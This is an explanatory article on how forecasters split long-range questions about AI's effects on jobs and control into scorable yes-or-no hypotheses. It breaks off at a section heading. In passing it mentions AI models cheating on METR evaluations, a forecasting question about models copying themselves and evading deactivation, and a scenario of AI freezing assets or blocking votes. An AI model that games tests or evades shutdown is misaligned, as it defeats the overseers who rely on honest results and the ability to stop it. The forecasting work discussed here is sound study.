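# Splitting long-range questions about AI progress into yes-or-no hypotheses: what is gained and what is distorted

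## What does it mean to split a question about AI's future into yes-or-no hypotheses?

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) centers on questions too broad to have a single answer, such as how capable AI systems will become, what they will do to jobs, whether they will stay under human control, who will own them and how governments will regulate them. Forecasters have to narrow these questions before they can assign probabilities. They usually do this by splitting each question into binary hypotheses, which are statements about the future that someone will later judge true or false. One example is "The share of Americans in work will fall below 50% before 2027." The statement "AI will change work profoundly" is too vague to qualify, because in ten years its defenders and critics could both claim to have been right.

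A question can be split in more than one way, and the choice affects what the resulting probabilities mean. "Will AI displace human workers?" is a convenient example because forecasters, economists and a government office have each split it differently.

### Thresholds, poles and links

The most direct method is to take a quantity that statisticians already measure, then pick a threshold and a date by which the quantity must cross it for the answer to be yes. *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (will_aldred, 2024) does this with the share of Americans in work. The question is on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities on public questions, and in late October 2025 the combined forecast of 106 people was 0.3%. Changing the threshold or the date makes a different hypothesis. The forecast was 1% for *Will the U.S. employment to population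 ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (Metaculus, 2024). For *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low (51.3%)* (Metaculus, 2023), it was 1.9% for 2026 and 8% for 2030.

None of these numbers answers the original question. The title of the COVID-19 question includes the words "due to AI or otherwise", so it could resolve yes because of a banking crisis that had nothing to do with AI. AI could also push millions of people out of their jobs and into new ones without moving the ratio much. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* is closer to the original question. Its 15 forecasters gave a median of 9.75% for 2030, with a range of 4.28% to 19.9%. Adding a threshold, say 10%, would turn that quantity into a yes-or-no hypothesis. The resolution criteria, the written rules for which evidence settles a question and who judges it, would then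 have to define which workers count as "replaced" by AI.

A two-pole question instead offers a choice between two described futures. In *The Six Hypotheses*, a self-published chapter on the future of AI, the choice is between AI complementing human workers (25.1%) and displacing them faster than new jobs emerge (74.9%). The chapter is not evidence about jobs, but it is a clear example of the format, which official work also uses. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists among its main uncertainties whether AI will "complement or substitute human labour". It uses a scale from 1, where AI mostly augments workers and creates many new roles, to 5, where AI mostly replaces them, so it does not force a choice between the two. But because there is only one scale, a step towards one pole is always a step away from the other.

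Forecasters can also split the question into linked hypotheses, where the answer to one bears on the answer to the next. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about AI and the economy often combine three questions: whether AI will become much more capable, what would happen to the economy if it did, and what governments should do about it. They separated these questions in their survey, first asking respondents for the probabilities of three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and in the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and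 14.0%, respectively.

The respondents then forecast the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They gave one overall forecast that included all their uncertainty about AI, and one for each scenario, assuming it had come true. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. For 2050, the median economist expected 58.3% overall and 55.0% in the rapid scenario.

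Links of this kind also help with the banking-crisis problem. In its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of forecasts about US jobs, Metaculus asks people to predict employment if the economy keeps growing, and again if AI stops improving on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). If the predicted change in employment is much smaller when AI stops improving than in the ordinary forecast, AI progress probably accounts for a good part of the expected change.

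### A negation is not an opposite pole

The event "the employment ratio falls below 50% before 2027" and its negation, "it does not", are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must occur. This follows from logic alone. A forecaster who gives the event a probability of 0.3% has therefore given its negation 99.7%. The negation covers outcomes as different as a boom, a mild recession and a ratio of 50.1%, so giving it a high probability does not mean expecting the economy to do well.

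Two described outcomes, such as "complement" and "displace", can both come true, because each makes a positive claim of its own. The Government Office for Science itself expects AI to augment some workers, while it may displace others on a significant scale. In US payroll records running to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy. But they also find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Anyone who had predicted either outcome could find support in these results. Forecasts are mixed too. When Metaculus launched the hub, it reported that forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2% by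 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. Growth in an occupation does not prove that AI complements the people in it, but "displacement" alone would describe that labour market poorly.

Both poles can also be false. In the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), about 54% of business executives expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24% expected it to create new ones, so at least a fifth named neither. The Government Office for Science describes such a world in its "Slow Burn" scenario, in which firms restrict what AI may do, displacement stays within certain roles and the economy gains little. The scenario scores 1 on the labour scale, the end that stands for "many new roles", although only a limited number of new roles appear in it. The scale has no natural place for a world where AI neither displaces nor creates many jobs, so such a world ends up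 at the complementary pole by default.

Adding detail to the two poles leaves more outcomes that fit neither. In *The Six Hypotheses*, the displacement pole includes net job losses of 21.4% by 2050, and the complementary pole includes a dramatic rise in productivity. Net losses of 5% with middling productivity would match neither description, yet the two probabilities add up to 100%.

A small table with invented numbers shows what the two-pole format leaves out. Suppose a forecaster treats "AI complements many workers" and "AI displaces many workers" as separate events, with suitable thresholds for "many", and divides her probability among the four combinations.

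| | AI displaces many | AI does not displace many | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI complements many** | 35% | 30% | 65% |
| **AI does not complement many** | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| **Total** | 60% | 40% | 100% |

A forecaster gives displacement a 60% probability and complementarity 65%. These can consistently add up to 125% because the two hypotheses can both be true. She puts 35% on both and 10% on neither. A single question that treated them as opposites would make her adjust the two probabilities to total 100%, and readers couldn't recover the 35% or the 10% from her answer.

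Asking separately whether or not each pole will happen avoids the problem, as does a rule that selects only one scenario. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be slow in some abilities and rapid in others, and asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. Only one scenario can be the best match, so the three are mutually exclusive, and the researchers checked that each person's probabilities summed to one.

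### The basic probability terms

The table also illustrates most of the vocabulary. A marginal probability is the probability of one event regardless of the others, such as the 60% for displacement. A joint probability is the probability that several events all happen, such as the 35% for displacement and complementarity together. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. If displacement happens, the probability of complementarity is 35/60, or about 58%, which is a little lower than its marginal probability of 65%.

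Multiplying a marginal probability by the matching conditional probability gives the joint probability. If we treat the economists' figures as one person's beliefs, the rapid scenario has a probability of 14%, and the median of 55.0% in that scenario means an even chance that participation in 2050 will be below 55.0%. The joint probability of rapid progress and participation below 55.0% is then 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.07, or 7%. The marginal probability of participation below 55.0% also includes the cases without rapid progress. If participation that low had a 20% chance in those cases (an invented figure), the marginal probability would be 0.07 + 0.86 × 0.20, or about 24%.

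Many forecasts concern a quantity or a date, and the natural way to express them is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the outcome will fall at or below each value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, puts the economists' 80% interval for participation in 2050, given rapid progress, at 45.5% to 61%. Together with the median, that interval gives three points on the curve: a probability of 10% at a participation rate of 45.5%, 50% at 55.0% and 90% at 61%. A yes-or-no hypothesis with a threshold of 55.0% corresponds to the middle point. Curves over dates work the same way. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2040 has given it a 25% chance of happening in the years between.

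The Brier score grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

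The Brier score also shows the problem with poles. When the two hypotheses are an event and its negation, the score is the same whichever one is judged. If displacement happens, a forecast of 74.9% for it scores 0.063, and so does the implied 25.1% for "no displacement". Now suppose the 25.1% is for complementarity instead, and AI displaces many workers and complements many others. The forecast still scores an excellent 0.063 if judged on displacement, but it scores 0.561 if judged on complementarity, which is worse than a coin flip.

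### Where the practice comes from

The requirement that questions be scorable comes from research on political forecasting. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why ordinary expert predictions are hard to refute. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and an expert whose predicted event doesn't happen can say that it nearly did or that it still will. A question with a threshold and a cut-off date rules out both of these replies.

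The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study of this kind in 2005, with about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts, who took part only on a promise of anonymity, were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, then ran an open tournament from 2011 to 2013. Five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, from the price of Brent crude to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and were ranked by cumulative Brier score. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2% of its forecasters each year into elite groups of "superforecasters". Karger and colleagues still recruit superforecasters, and 38 of them completed the survey on AI and the economy.

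AI forecasters adopted the method gradually. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observe that most earlier predictions were about machine intelligence in general, which had no agreed measure. They cite one exception. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. The prediction had a clear threshold because chess had a rating scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked a panel of experts what the field should work on, and one question the experts raised was how to break down abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast. Metaculus was already hosting questions about AI by then. Standing panels came later, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys computer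 scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers every month.

Scenario planning has a different purpose. The Government Office for Science offers its five scenarios for 2030 as tools for testing policies. It expects the real future to mix elements of them and attaches no likelihoods. Unlike a yes-or-no hypothesis, which must eventually be answered, a scenario can therefore be useful without coming true.

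## What must a yes-or-no hypothesis define before it can be settled?

A yes-or-no hypothesis works only if people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it came true. A threshold and a date are not enough to ensure this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI experts about future events that would change their minds, then turned the answers into questions with resolution criteria. They print each expert's rough idea beside the finished question, so readers can see what the conversion added and lost.

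### The parts of a definition

One expert's idea was AI "autonomously buying goods or services" worth more than $1 million a year. The finished question resolves yes if, by 2030, a senior executive of a goods-producing, retail or wholesale company with at least $500 million in annual revenue says that AI systems autonomously perform at least 40% of the company's purchasing functions. It also resolves yes if a survey of chief executives finds that S&P 500 companies complete an average of 10% of their purchasing without direct human involvement, or if AI products for complex purchasing decisions reach $10 billion in revenue or a million users.

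A hypothesis must define the quantity it measures. The expert was thinking of money spent, but the question measures the share of purchasing functions. If a company's AI reorders screws and stationery while people negotiate the big contracts, the AI might handle 40% of purchasing functions but only a small part of the budget.

The expert's $1 million threshold would be only 0.2% of revenue at the smallest qualifying company, so a trivial amount of automation could reach it. Even outcomes that seem to need no numerical threshold usually get one. For example, McCaslin and colleagues define human extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

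**Population.** The 40% threshold may be easier to reach than the 10% one because a single unusual company anywhere in the world can meet it. There were 1,922 listed companies with sales of $1 billion or more in 2013, according to the question's background note. The 10% threshold applies to the average of a fixed group of large firms, most of which would have to change how they buy things.

A yes-or-no hypothesis must define its cut-off date. "By 2030" could mean before 1 January 2030 or before the end of that year. Some other questions in the same collection avoid this ambiguity by using "by the end of 2030". The definition should also state whether the event itself or the report of it must come before the deadline, since official statistics often appear months after the event.

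A hypothesis must name the data source that will settle it. An executive who wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate, and nobody may ever run a survey of chief executives. Good sources also revise their figures. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, in skilled-human time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In February 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, as akimakimov (2026) recorded at the time in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog. METR later revised the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. A question with a 12-hour threshold would have resolved yes on the first figure and no on the revised one, so its criteria must specify in advance which figure counts.

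A yes-or-no hypothesis must name who will judge unclear cases. The purchasing question doesn't name anyone to decide what "autonomously" means when a manager approves a thousand AI-drafted orders with one click.

A hypothesis needs a **fallback** in case the source meant to settle it disappears. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a person and a program and try to tell which is which. According to the essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, the contest last ran in 2019, without judges. Two years later, five forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) still gave a median date of July 2031. Metaculus settled the question as "Ambiguous".

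McCaslin and colleagues guard against this in a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. They list four market research firms and accept a report from any of them. The question can still be resolved if three of the firms close, but it also becomes easier to resolve yes, because the highest of the four estimates is enough. Naming one firm as the source, and the others as replacements in a fixed order, would avoid that bias and still protect against closures.

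### Choices that often go unstated

A definition can contain all of these parts and still leave forecasters answering different questions.

A hypothesis may leave unclear whether something has to be possible, planned or in use. One expert suggested "countries incorporating AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process". In the finished question, an official's statement that a nuclear power *plans* to put AI into its weapons control system is enough for a yes, even if the plan later fails. The answer to a question about engineered pathogens depends on how many experts think someone could make one within 70 years, even if nobody does. Forecasters who expect a technology to work long before anyone is willing to use it will give very different probabilities for "possible" and "in use".

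Success can also mean either a single demonstration or reliable performance. A system that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of passing a test that requires at least one success in five independent attempts, but it would usually fail a test that requires at least four.

A hypothesis must also define whether forecasters should account for events that could interrupt AI development. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 60% chance of reaching some capability by 2035 if development continues, and that there is a 20% chance of a war, a catastrophe or an agreed pause that would prevent it. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Another forecaster with identical beliefs, who assumes that the question is about uninterrupted development, will answer 60%, and the 12-point gap would look like a disagreement about AI.

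Writing the assumption into the question helps, but it can make the question impossible to settle. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a forecast of high risk that prompts people to reduce the risk. Asking what the risk would be if nobody took any measures avoids this problem, but the question can't be settled once somebody does. Sempere also points out that rewards are less effective for extreme outcomes. If AI brings unimaginable wealth, a prize for having predicted it is worth very little, so a forecaster who cares about the prize has a reason to bet against that outcome.

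### "Administrative disempowerment"

One of the most carefully specified questions in *Conditional Trees* began as an expert's description of a "warning shot". In the expert's scenario, AI would take away many people's control over their lives in some important administrative domain, for example through a blacklist. This would cause significant harm, and the response would be insufficient. The finished question resolves yes if AI systems do any of several listed things by 2030.

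| What AI systems do | Threshold | Comparison in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | At least 1% of a country's population, or domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; several Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
| Prevent voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a national election in a liberal democracy | Disenfranchised felons make up about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
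| Restrict movement | More than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of a country's population for at least three months | None |
| Legally restrict housing or employment | More than 5% of a country's citizens for at least a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

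Numerical thresholds help forecasters picture what "lots of people" means. In the United States, 3% of residents is about 10 million people, or roughly 120 times the length of the No Fly List. The voting threshold is twice the share of Americans who cannot vote because of a felony, and the housing threshold is 25 times the share on a sex offender registry. These comparisons also show that some thresholds are harder to meet than others. If each of the 800,000 UK accounts belonged to a different person, they would represent about 1.2% of the British population, which is already above the threshold for frozen assets. That case still doesn't count, because AI must be responsible and the freeze must last a year.

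Serious harms can fall just below these thresholds. If AI systems froze the savings of 5% of a country's people for eleven months, many would lose their homes, but the question would still resolve no. It would also resolve no if AI permanently shut an ethnic minority making up 0.9% of the population out of the banking system, as long as the frozen assets were worth less than 0.5% of GDP, because both thresholds are measured against the whole country. Wrongly discarding 4.9% of the votes could change who governs a country without reaching the 5% threshold. Harms of different kinds are not added together either, so a country would meet none of the conditions if AI froze the assets of 0.9% of its people, worth 0.4% of GDP, grounded another 2.9% and kept 4.9% out of certain jobs. The conditions also omit welfare benefits, medical care and immigration status.

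The one-year minimum also shortens the period forecasters are predicting. If "by 2030" means before 1 January 2030, a freeze that starts in February 2029 is too late to count.

Events that the expert would not have counted could also produce a yes. The finished question no longer requires significant harm or an insufficient response, so an accurate fraud filter that kept 1% of a population from part of their money for a year would qualify. AI age checks that keep children off social media might also qualify, since children are more than 10% of the population in most countries. But the criteria exclude parts of the internet that are "illegal at the time of restriction", so the answer could depend on whether the law bans children from using the sites or bans the sites from admitting them.

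The hardest word to judge is "responsible", which has no number attached. When a program flags an account and a bank employee freezes it, people can reasonably disagree about whether AI was responsible. The question includes five detailed sets of thresholds but doesn't specify a dataset or a judge to settle that disagreement.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Journalists and researchers often cite Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. In fact it is a forecast of when a single system will meet four conditions:

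- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
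- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam problem, which rules out four separate programs behind one interface.

The question requires one system to meet every condition. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued that only the Atari game was left, but he was counting conditions met by different models. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing condition. His list is good evidence that the individual tests have become easy, but it does not show that any single system had met every condition except the Atari game.

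The Winograd and SAT conditions are obsolete as measures of ability, because models that were already old in 2026 could pass them. The SAT condition's limit on training data could still prevent a yes, even for a system far better at mathematics than any student. The training data of a model trained on much of the public internet probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and developers seldom publish enough about their data to prove otherwise.

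The Turing condition refers to a contest that no longer exists, and its difficulty depends on how closely a replacement must copy the original. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked to GPT-4.5 and another person for five minutes, then guessed which was human. In the Loebner finals, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes per round, and the program had to fool half of the judges. The longer format lets an expert keep probing any weakness they find. It also penalises ability, since an exact figure for Norway's population would give the program away. A polite refusal to discuss weapons, which most commercial models would produce, would also reveal it. An AI company could therefore have a system capable of passing but never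 build a version that pretends to know as little as a human.

Only the Atari condition tests something people still disputed in 2026, and even that may be unresolved only because nobody has run and published the right test. The history of the median date suggests that these details matter a lot.

| Reading | Median date | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 21 months |
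| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 10 months |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast moved 20 months later while 18 months went by. AI improved a great deal in that time, so the date should have come closer if it tracked capability. Instead, forecasters behaved as if a yes were always about two years away. This happens when people expect the same chance of a yes every month, because each month without one pushes the median back by a month. That expectation fits a question whose remaining obstacles are a defunct contest, undisclosed training data and an Atari test that someone has to choose to run.

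Capability still matters. The Decoder reported an earlier fall in the median from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, which is far too large to attribute to details of the wording. The date also came forward by more than nine months between June and October 2026, when OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. But the lower quartile in the October reading was 23 September 2026, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date. Others probably came from people who thought an existing system already qualified, in which case they were predicting how Metaculus would interpret its own rules.

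The same page also has a question about the first "general AI system", with harder conditions that include a physical task. Its median was 8 November 2030, more than three years after the first question's, so anyone who quotes "the Metaculus date for AGI" has to choose between the two.

### When the measure decides the answer

Even a question that specifies an exact number can have two correct answers if there are two ways to measure that number. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an AI system must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps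 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

A hypothesis that an AI system would score at least 85% by the end of September 2026 was therefore false on the Standard harness and true on the Provider Adapter. Both results are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with features its developer built for it. A forecaster should prefer the Standard harness for comparing companies and the Provider Adapter for judging what customers can get from the model.

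A hypothesis may also need to specify the reasoning effort allowed, because naming the harness does not settle every threshold. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. With a 50% threshold, the answer is yes at the three highest settings and no at the other three. Asking about "the best score at any setting" would remove the ambiguity, though a cost limit would also matter, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

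Cheating creates a similar problem for time horizons. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting cheated runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. If the hypothesis set a threshold of 24 hours, the answer would be no at the lowest figure and yes at the other two. The right rule depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An employer who needs the work done properly should count cheating as failure, while a security researcher worried about what the model can achieve by any means might want to count at least some of it as success.

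Even an official statistic can shift when a survey question is reworded. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI, and in November 2025 it broadened the question. The share of firms reporting AI use went from about 10% to about 18%, without a matching jump in actual use. A hypothesis that the share would pass 15% by the end of 2025 would have been on track to resolve no under the old wording and yes under the new one. Quoting the survey question in the criteria, and explaining what to do if it changes, removes an ambiguity that citing only "the Census Bureau's figure" leaves open.

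Some forecasters now write such conditions into their predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicts that AI will match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or a video game of comparable difficulty. The model may not be fine-tuned (given extra training) for the task, and its scaffold (the software around it) must be generic. These conditions remove the ambiguity that divided the ARC-AGI-3 results, although someone must still judge what counts as "typical ten-year-old" performance.

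### Strict and loose definitions

Each added condition makes a hypothesis easier to judge but may also move it further from the original concern. In McCaslin and colleagues' collection, for example, one expert suggested a "doubling of economic growth rate due to AI". The finished question requires annual output in the US or EU to exceed 115% of its previous high, and software and information services to make up more than 15% of US GDP. US growth has been around 2% to 3% a year, so doubling it would mean 4% to 6%, far short of the 15% growth required. The software share replaces "due to AI", which no statistical office measures, but AI could speed up growth through medicine or manufacturing instead.

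Another expert suggested "no progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030". The finished version requires heavy and rising private investment in AI, and fewer than 70% of people in the median surveyed country saying that AI has mostly been bad for society. The question could still resolve yes even if governments passed strict AI laws in every major economy.

Loose definitions keep a question's meaning but postpone the argument over what counts as a yes. A market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its subject from the Metaculus question but replaced the four tests with agreement among "industry experts". It didn't list the experts or specify what share had to agree. One trader bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, although neither was in the market's rule. Another wanted to bet but rejected the rule because they thought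 industry experts were biased. The price at the time of those comments implied a 29% chance, but it is hard to know what event that probability referred to.

Sempere thinks neither loose nor precise wording is great, because loose wording leaves forecasters talking about slightly different things and precise wording takes a lot of work. His colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Sempere defines a "leading lab" precisely, as one that has, within the last two years, trained a model using at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to that time. This definition includes newcomers and Chinese companies that a list of names would miss, but it works only while someone keeps track of the largest training runs. He sees some promise in asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index, so that no single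 bad definition decides the result, though this takes more resources and can bore the forecasters.

An expert panel can settle a question without changing its meaning. No count can establish that a response was "insufficient" or that an AI system is "aligned", but informed people can often recognise a clear case. A panel could have applied the two conditions that were dropped from the disempowerment question, using the five thresholds as guidance. It could also have ignored absurd cases, such as a yes caused by children's age checks. Karger and colleagues rely on an imagined panel to judge which of their three scenarios of AI progress fits best, because no single statistic could determine this.

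The objection is that forecasters then have to predict the judges as well as the world. McCaslin and colleagues' question about "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI resolves yes if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition it uses, says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. Carlsmith is the best person to say what he meant, but such a system could exist while he was only 80% confident, and the answer would then be no. If he is unavailable, people who were researchers in 2022 at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, would nominate a panel to judge instead. A sceptic about AI risk could fairly object to both arrangements.

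Rules about who picks the panel, how many people sit on it and what share must agree partly answer this objection, and the "weak AGI" market had none of them. Even with such rules, the verdict still depends on who is on the panel. The pathogen question requires at least 60% of its panel to agree on feasibility, so on a panel of ten, replacing one of six believers with a doubter changes the answer to no. Choosing members from both sides of the debate would make a yes more convincing, but it would also make the 60% threshold harder to reach, so forecasters would have to lower their probabilities even though the technology had not changed.

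## What do forecasters gain from yes-or-no hypotheses?

A yes-or-no hypothesis with careful resolution criteria will have the same answer for everyone, so forecasters can score their predictions, combine them and trade on them. People who disagree about AI can also find out which events they disagree about, and commit in advance to what would change their minds. However, careful criteria take time to write, and they often leave out part of the original concern.

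### Scoring, combining and trading

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project with 22 people, half worried about AI risk and half sceptical. One of their questions was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a test environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

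If the answer is no, the sceptic's Brier score will be 0.0001 and the concerned participant's 0.0625. If it is yes, the scores will be 0.9801 and 0.5625. The answer will also be evidence about whose picture of AI is better. For someone who starts out trusting both equally, the new odds between them will be the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to what happened. A yes would favour the concerned participant by 25 to 1. A no would favour the sceptic by only 0.99 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1, because the concerned participant also thought a no was likely. Ten independent questions like this one would all have to resolve no to favour the sceptic by 16 to 1.

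Forecasts of the same event can also be averaged, although the method matters when people disagree widely. At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.1%. The ordinary mean of these two figures is about 12.6%. Another common method, which converts the probabilities to odds (1 to 3 and 1 to 999), multiplies them and takes the square root, gives odds of about 1 to 55, or 1.8%. Anyone who quotes a group's forecast should therefore say how the answers were combined.

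A market lets people bet on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a contract costs 29 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 11 cents by buying it. If enough people agree with her, their purchases push the price up. The price therefore reflects what traders believe, and anyone who spots a mistake in it can profit.

But nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, and few traders would wait until 2100 for a payout. Forecasters who care about such outcomes need questions about earlier events that bear on them.

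### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a way to find those nearer events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, each for about an hour. Each interviewee first answered the study's "ultimate question" by estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100.

The interviewees then brainstormed events that would raise their estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030. They picked the best one, described it in more detail and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. The interviewer repeated these steps for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram that branches into yes and no at each event and ends with a probability of extinction for each path. The researchers offered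 $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers chose a shortlist using these answers and rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered smaller random selections. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a site where people trade on forecasts.

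### How value of information works

Value of information measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to a question to move her belief. It takes into account both the size of each possible change and its probability. Asking about a very alarming event can therefore teach her almost nothing if the event is unlikely enough, as can asking about a very likely event that is irrelevant to her forecast.

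Call the ultimate question U and the nearer event c. The formula is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens. D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this distance the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecaster doesn't change her mind and grows as the two probabilities move apart.

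Rosenberg and colleagues use the same measure and give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If AI does not do this, she must lower her estimate to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%, because her current 20% has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities.

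With logarithms to base 10, the distance from 20% to 28% is 0.00797, and the distance from 20% to 15.7% is 0.00267. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

The answer to the most informative question possible would settle whether the catastrophe will happen. That question's value is −0.20 log 0.20 − 0.80 log 0.80, or 0.217. The question about AI copying itself is worth 2.08% of that maximum. Although Alice expects the answer to move her forecast by several percentage points either way, she will be almost as unsure about the catastrophe as before.

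McCaslin and colleagues report most of their results as a percentage of the maximum, because someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn. This makes comparisons between sceptics and worried experts fairer, but it can make a rare event look surprisingly important. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. This person saw a 0.5% chance of a yes on the "administrative disempowerment" question, which is about AI denying people access to things like money, votes or jobs, and would raise the chance of extinction to 10% if that happened. The question was worth 25% of this person's maximum, about 12 times Alice's percentage, but only 0.0009 in absolute terms, about a fifth as much as Alice's.

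### Were the new questions better?

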